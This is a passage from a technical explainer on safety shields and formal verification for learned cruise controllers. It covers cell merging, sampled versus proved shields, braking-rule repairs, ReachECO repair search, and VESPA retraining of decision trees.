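The first box covers the whole top row. It cannot extend to speed 10, because Ego may only brake there at distances 20 and 21. The second box covers two speeds and two distances, and the remaining eight cells form three more boxes. This reduces the 18 cells to five boxes, which a tree with four questions can separate.

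The third rule has no effect on a uniform grid, where a step always takes in whole cells. It matters when CAAP runs again on its own result, which can reduce the number of boxes further. Without the rule, a large new box could cut an old one into several pieces and increase the total. If a step breaks only the third rule, CAAP tries to extend the new box to cover the old one completely.

A second program turns the boxes into a tree. It looks for questions that cut through as few boxes as possible and leave about the same number on each side. Some cuts are unavoidable, such as when four long boxes surround a fifth like the blades of a windmill, because every straight line across the whole area then cuts at least one box. Brorholt and colleagues found that these cuts add a negligible number of boxes compared with the number that merging removes.

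| System | Cells | Boxes after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk against the clock | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 |

Half of the ball's cells describe a ball that has already stopped, so they are easy to merge. A better choice of variables can help even more than merging. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed, 1,300 cells were enough, and CAAP reduced them to 79 boxes. For the two cars, a similar variable would be the distance left between them after both have braked to their lowest speed.

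Merging adds no risk, but the shield on the grid is not proved safe, because the simulations can miss an outcome. If the system behaves randomly, Coshy samples the outcomes by repeating each simulation a set number of times. Suppose Front chooses at random among its three actions, and a cell is dangerous only when a simulation starts from one particular point and Front brakes. Twenty repetitions from that point would miss the danger with a probability of (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. A fine grid has thousands of cells along the edge of the safe set, so the simulations could still miss a dangerous one.

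The earlier experiments with the bouncing ball show that such errors happen. With only two points per dimension in each cell, Brorholt and colleagues obtained a shield that let the ball stop in one of the test runs. With four points, they found no unsafe run. They also computed a shield that was proved safe, replacing the simulations with JuliaReach, which encloses all possible states. This computation took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for the sampled version on an equally fine grid.

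A one-step check could prove that a shield built by sampling is safe, because the induction works for any set that the controller never leaves. A program would test every box of states that the shield treats as safe, using exact or enclosing calculations. This is easy for the two cars because the formula for the distance is exact. For the ball, merging cells would reduce the number of boxes to test from millions to a few thousand, although larger boxes tend to give looser bounds. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues listed formally verifying their shields as future work.

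## When the check fails: repairing a learned cruise controller

A failed check shows that a controller is unsafe, and often how it crashes, but doesn't fix it. Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019) made one cruise controller safe by adding a single braking rule, in *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*. Newer methods search for repairs automatically.

### A braking rule for a controller learned from people

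The controller that Lin and colleagues checked imitates human drivers on motorways. It is an automaton, a chart of driving modes with arrows that show when the car changes modes, and people can read it much as they read a tree. To build it, a program sorts all combinations of distance, relative speed and Ego's own speed into ten groups. It learns from recordings in which order and how quickly drivers move between these groups, and combines similar stretches of driving into modes. In each mode, a weighted sum gives Ego's acceleration. In the version with only one mode, the formula is

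a = 0.0425 · (f − e) + 0.0051 · (d − D),

where D = 22.37 + 0.1 · e is the distance that the driver wants to keep.

Lin and colleagues translated the automaton for SpaceEx, a program that follows sets of states through such charts. Because the recordings don't cover every situation, the researchers added arrows that return the automaton to its initial state when something unfamiliar happens. In the check, Front could drive in any way within its speed and braking limits. The check failed, and they concluded that the controller can cause a collision.

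They explain this by the lack of emergency braking in the recordings. By their calculation, the formula brakes at only 1.68 m/s² in the worst case, although the car can brake at 4 m/s². It also brakes late. Suppose Ego drives at its top speed of 33 m/s, 150 m behind Front, which drives at a constant 22 m/s. The formula gives −0.47 + 0.63 = 0.16, so Ego doesn't slow down yet. It begins to brake at a distance of about 117 m and hits Front after roughly 15 seconds, while still about 8 m/s faster. Full braking would have needed only 15 m.

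The rule they added overrides the automaton. Ego brakes fully whenever it would take less than a set time, for instance two seconds, to reach Front's current position at its present speed. At 33 m/s, two seconds correspond to 66 m. With this rule, SpaceEx proved that no collision can happen, under these assumptions:

- Front never drives slower than 22 m/s on the motorway or 3 m/s in town, and never accelerates.
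- Neither car brakes harder than 4 m/s².
- Ego starts 150 m behind Front.

The minimum speed excludes a traffic jam on the motorway. Suppose Ego drives at 33 m/s, 66 m behind Front, which drives at 22 m/s and then brakes to a stop. Front stops after 60.5 m, so Ego has 126.5 m to stop but needs 136 m. In town, a two-second gap would be slightly too short even under the assumptions. If Ego drives at 22 m/s and Front at 3 m/s, Ego starts to brake at 44 m but needs 45 m, so the proof for town traffic presumably uses a slightly longer time.

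The proof doesn't depend on what the automaton learned. Lin and colleagues also tested a follower that may choose any acceleration, and it was safe with the same rule. The rule therefore works like a shield, and Ego's human-like driving has to come from the automaton. To measure how human-like it was, they compared simulated drives with those of real drivers. These are the results for the automaton with several modes:

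| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error over whole drives | 0.108 | 0.104 |
| Error one step ahead | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.004 | 0.037 |

The rule barely changed the error, which stayed below that of a conventional controller (0.139) and a neural network (0.241) with the same rule. Jerk increased tenfold but was still lower than that of the human drivers (0.057). Lin and colleagues also proved the safety of a second rule, which makes Ego brake as soon as the distance falls below its full braking distance. They advise against it because the large gaps would cause traffic jams.

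### Why the last action is too late

A headway rule is easy to find because drivers already know it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, by Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, presents ReachECO, a method for finding repairs when no such rule is known.

Forbidding the last action before a collision may not repair the controller, because the mistake can come much earlier. For example, the faulty tree accelerates at a distance of 39 with both cars at 10, and this error can take ten seconds to bring the distance down to 5. Ego brakes as hard as it can for the last nine of those seconds, so any other action then would be worse. A different action would help only in the first second, when Ego could have held its speed.

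ReachECO searches for this point as follows:

1. Follow all states forward from the starting set, one control period at a time, until a box of states can lead to a collision or to a state that the program knows to be lost.
2. Try other actions for that box. If one of them gets the car safely through the period, store it as a repair.
3. If none does, go back one period to the box from which the car came, and look for an action that allows two safe periods. Keep going back as long as necessary, and require one more safe period each time.
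4. Change the controller, then resume step 1 from the earliest period that the change affects.

In the example, the program would go back nine times and then show that holding the speed allows ten safe periods. An action can also lead to several boxes, and the car then needs a safe action in each.

During the search, the program records boxes from which every allowed action leads to lost states. It can then detect a mistake as soon as the car enters such a box, without following the car to the collision.

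### Two repairs for the same cell

These controllers divide the states into rectangular cells and take one action in each cell, so repairs for different failures can conflict. For example, a car might avoid one collision only by steering left in a certain cell, and another only by steering right in the same cell.

The program stores every repair it finds for a failure so that it has more options. A solver then searches for a set of actions, one per cell, that resolves all the failures together and stays as close as possible to the original actions. Finding the closest set can take a very long time, so after 60 seconds the program accepts the best one found so far.

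If no combination works, the program goes back another period for some of the conflicting repairs, to keep the car from reaching the cell that way. Repairs that begin at the starting states cannot go back any further. The program never discards them, but it may discard older repairs to make room for them. If the repairs at the starting states conflict with each other, the program stops and returns "unknown".

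Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe, either for a fixed number of control periods or, if the sets of states stop adding new states, for unlimited time. This property, called soundness, holds because the program rechecks every affected period after each change.

They also prove that the program always terminates. There are finitely many cells and actions, so there are only finitely many possible controllers, and every failure rules out at least the current one. The proof assumes that the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists.

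Completeness means that ReachECO finds a safe controller if there is one that uses the same cells and that the program's approximate sets are precise enough to prove safe. This guarantee also requires the program to try every action, which Kresse and colleagues call "largely aspirational" because there can be so many. If it tries only a few actions, the guarantee covers only repairs that use those. An answer of "unknown" therefore doesn't prove that the controller can't be repaired.

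### Five cruise controllers

The experiment uses the cruise model from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024). Front drives at a constant speed, so the state is just the distance and the speed difference. Ego decides every 0.1 seconds and can change the speed difference at up to 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. When approaching Front at 20 m/s, Ego can therefore avoid a collision from just over 2 m away, whereas it would need 100 m at the running example's 2 m/s². The experiment shows whether the repair method works, but its distances don't apply to real cars.

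The five controllers are Boolean circuits of a type that Kresse and Lampert developed for small, fast hardware (*Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, 2025). Such a circuit compares each measurement with a series of thresholds and feeds the yes-or-no answers into small tables. Each table gives one output bit for every combination of six input bits, and the sum of the final bits determines the action. The circuit can be trained much like a neural network. Kresse and Lampert note that an engineer can see which measurements and thresholds it uses. In the cruise experiment, however, 256 tables lie between those thresholds and the action, so the circuit is much harder to follow than a small tree. The 81 thresholds for each of the two variables divide the state space into 82 · 82 = 6,724 cells.

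Before the repair, the five controllers collided in 12% to 33% of their test drives. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. The proof covers about 96% of the safe starting states in which Ego is less than 100 m behind Front and approaching it.

| | Program knows all lost states | Program knows only what a collision is |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it tries | 11 | full braking only |
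| Time for check and repair | 2 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Changed cells | 91 | 153 |
| States with a different action | 8.2% | 12.6% |

Most changes lie close to the edge of the safe set, even when the program wasn't given that edge, but supplying it makes the repair much faster. For starting distances below 30 m, the repair took 163 seconds when the program was neither given the lost states nor recorded them during the search. Recording them reduced this to 29 seconds, and supplying them all at the start reduced it to 3 seconds. At 100 m, trying all 11 actions without being given the lost states was no longer feasible, because the program would have had to search 11 or more periods ahead.

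The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, mainly because each collision had carried a 2,000-point penalty. If a drive with a collision earned about −2,000 in total, the other drives averaged about 3,880 before the repair, so the loss in comfort reward is less than 1%. This estimate is rough, and the drives without a collision probably had easier starting positions. Apart from the collision penalty, the reward only favours gentle acceleration and braking and penalises distances over 200 m, so it doesn't show whether the repaired cars follow Front less closely.

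Kresse and colleagues also tried retraining the circuits on the failures and rechecking them until they passed. This gave a proof too, but it took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of the states. Another method retrained a neural network without information about the lost states, and none of its five runs produced a controller that avoided all collisions in tests. A third method, which adds local patches to a neural network, changed the action in only 1.2% of the states, but the checking program could not handle the patched network. Before any repairs, that network was also safer than most of the circuits.

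### From circuits to trees

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO only on Boolean circuits, not on decision trees. We can only infer whether it would work on trees, but there is good reason to expect that it could. The method requires a finite number of rectangular cells with one action each. If a tree has axis-aligned questions and one action per leaf, each leaf is such a cell. The eleven-node cruise tree doesn't meet the requirement, because its questions are formulas and its leaves allow several actions.

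The main difference is that a leaf can be much larger than a cell of the circuit. Changing the action in a whole leaf could affect many states in which nothing was wrong, so the program would often have to divide the leaf first. Here is the faulty tree from the earlier example, for both cars at 10 and distances above 21:

```
Before:
d ≤ 38 ?
├─ yes: hold
└─ no:  accelerate

After:
d ≤ 38 ?
├─ yes: hold
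└─ no:  d ≤ 39 ?
        ├─ yes: hold
        └─ no:  accelerate
```

The patch adds two nodes. An engineer would instead change the threshold from 38 to 39, which adds none. A program could get the same result by repairing the tree and then merging neighbouring leaves that have the same action.

Other patches add more nodes. Cutting a rectangular region out of the middle of a leaf takes up to four questions with two variables and up to six with three, and each question adds two nodes. If each of the 91 changed cells in the cruise experiment needed four separate questions, the tree would grow by 728 nodes. The real number would probably be far lower, because neighbouring cells can share questions. But the edge of the safe set is curved, so the patches would still form a staircase along it, while a person could describe the edge with one formula.

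A repair can barely change how a controller behaves and still add a lot to its size. In another experiment, on spacecraft docking, ReachECO changed fewer than 0.001% of one controller's cells, but that was still 3,309 cells, and the patch nearly doubled the size of the circuit. Some patches may also be unnecessary. In a steering task, the original controller had no accidents in 1,000 test drives, but it failed the check, and ReachECO changed 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether these cells contained rare accidents or only false alarms. In a tree, each false alarm could add questions whose purpose a reader couldn't work out.

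ReachECO would also have to handle a Front that brakes. It already requires a safe action for each box that can follow, so it could treat Front's choices the same way, but the number of boxes would grow quickly.

### Training a tree on its own failures

VESPA, the method by König and colleagues, adapts decision trees directly. When its check finds states that violate the safety property, VESPA goes back a fixed number of steps and continues training the tree, starting half of the practice runs from these earlier states. Starting at the violation itself would be useless for the same reason that forbidding the last action is useless. After each round of training, VESPA checks the tree again and keeps the new version only if it passes the check for at least as many steps as the old one, or from more starting states.

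König and colleagues tested this on cart-pole and the mountain car, but not on cruise control. They also ran the same loop with ordinary starting states to find out whether the failures helped.

| | Before | Ordinary starting states | Starting from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: steps proved safe, out of 200 | 64 | at least 85 | at least 93 |
| Cart-pole: average reward, out of 500 | 496 | 477 | 423 |
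| Mountain car: runs with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

For cart-pole, two rounds of training with the failures achieved as much as ten rounds with ordinary starting states. But the program could not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps, again mostly because it ran out of memory. The reward also fell. A likely reason is that practice runs ended at step 200, while the test counts 500. For the mountain car, the proofs cover every starting position in the standard task, and the reward rose slightly. The loop with ordinary starting states did nearly as well, so most of that success came from further training and repeated checks.

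Unlike ReachECO, VESPA isn't guaranteed to find a safe tree if one exists. Its advantage is that the tree doesn't grow with each repair, because training adjusts the existing questions and actions. But training can adjust any of them, so an engineer who has already read the tree may have to reread all of it.

Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, propose a way to limit this work. Their program decides for each part of a tree whether to keep it or grow it again, and it minimises

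errors + α · (all nodes) + β · (new nodes),

where α and β set the price of a larger tree and of more material to review. If a question changes, that node and everything below it count as new. With their recommended settings, the updated trees were only a fraction of a percent less accurate than completely retrained ones. Simmons and colleagues worked with trees that classify data, not with controllers, and counted nodes instead of measuring how long people take to review them.

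A cruise controller's safety can't be traded off against other terms in a sum, so a program would have to consider only trees that pass the safety check and choose among those by size and number of new nodes. Keeping the tree small can conflict with keeping the number of new nodes low. In the small tree above, changing 38 to 39 and adding a question both produce three new nodes by this count. If hundreds of nodes lay below the question d ≤ 38, changing its threshold would make all of them count as new, while a patch at a single leaf would still add only three. The patch would then be easier to review, but many patches would make the whole tree harder to understand.
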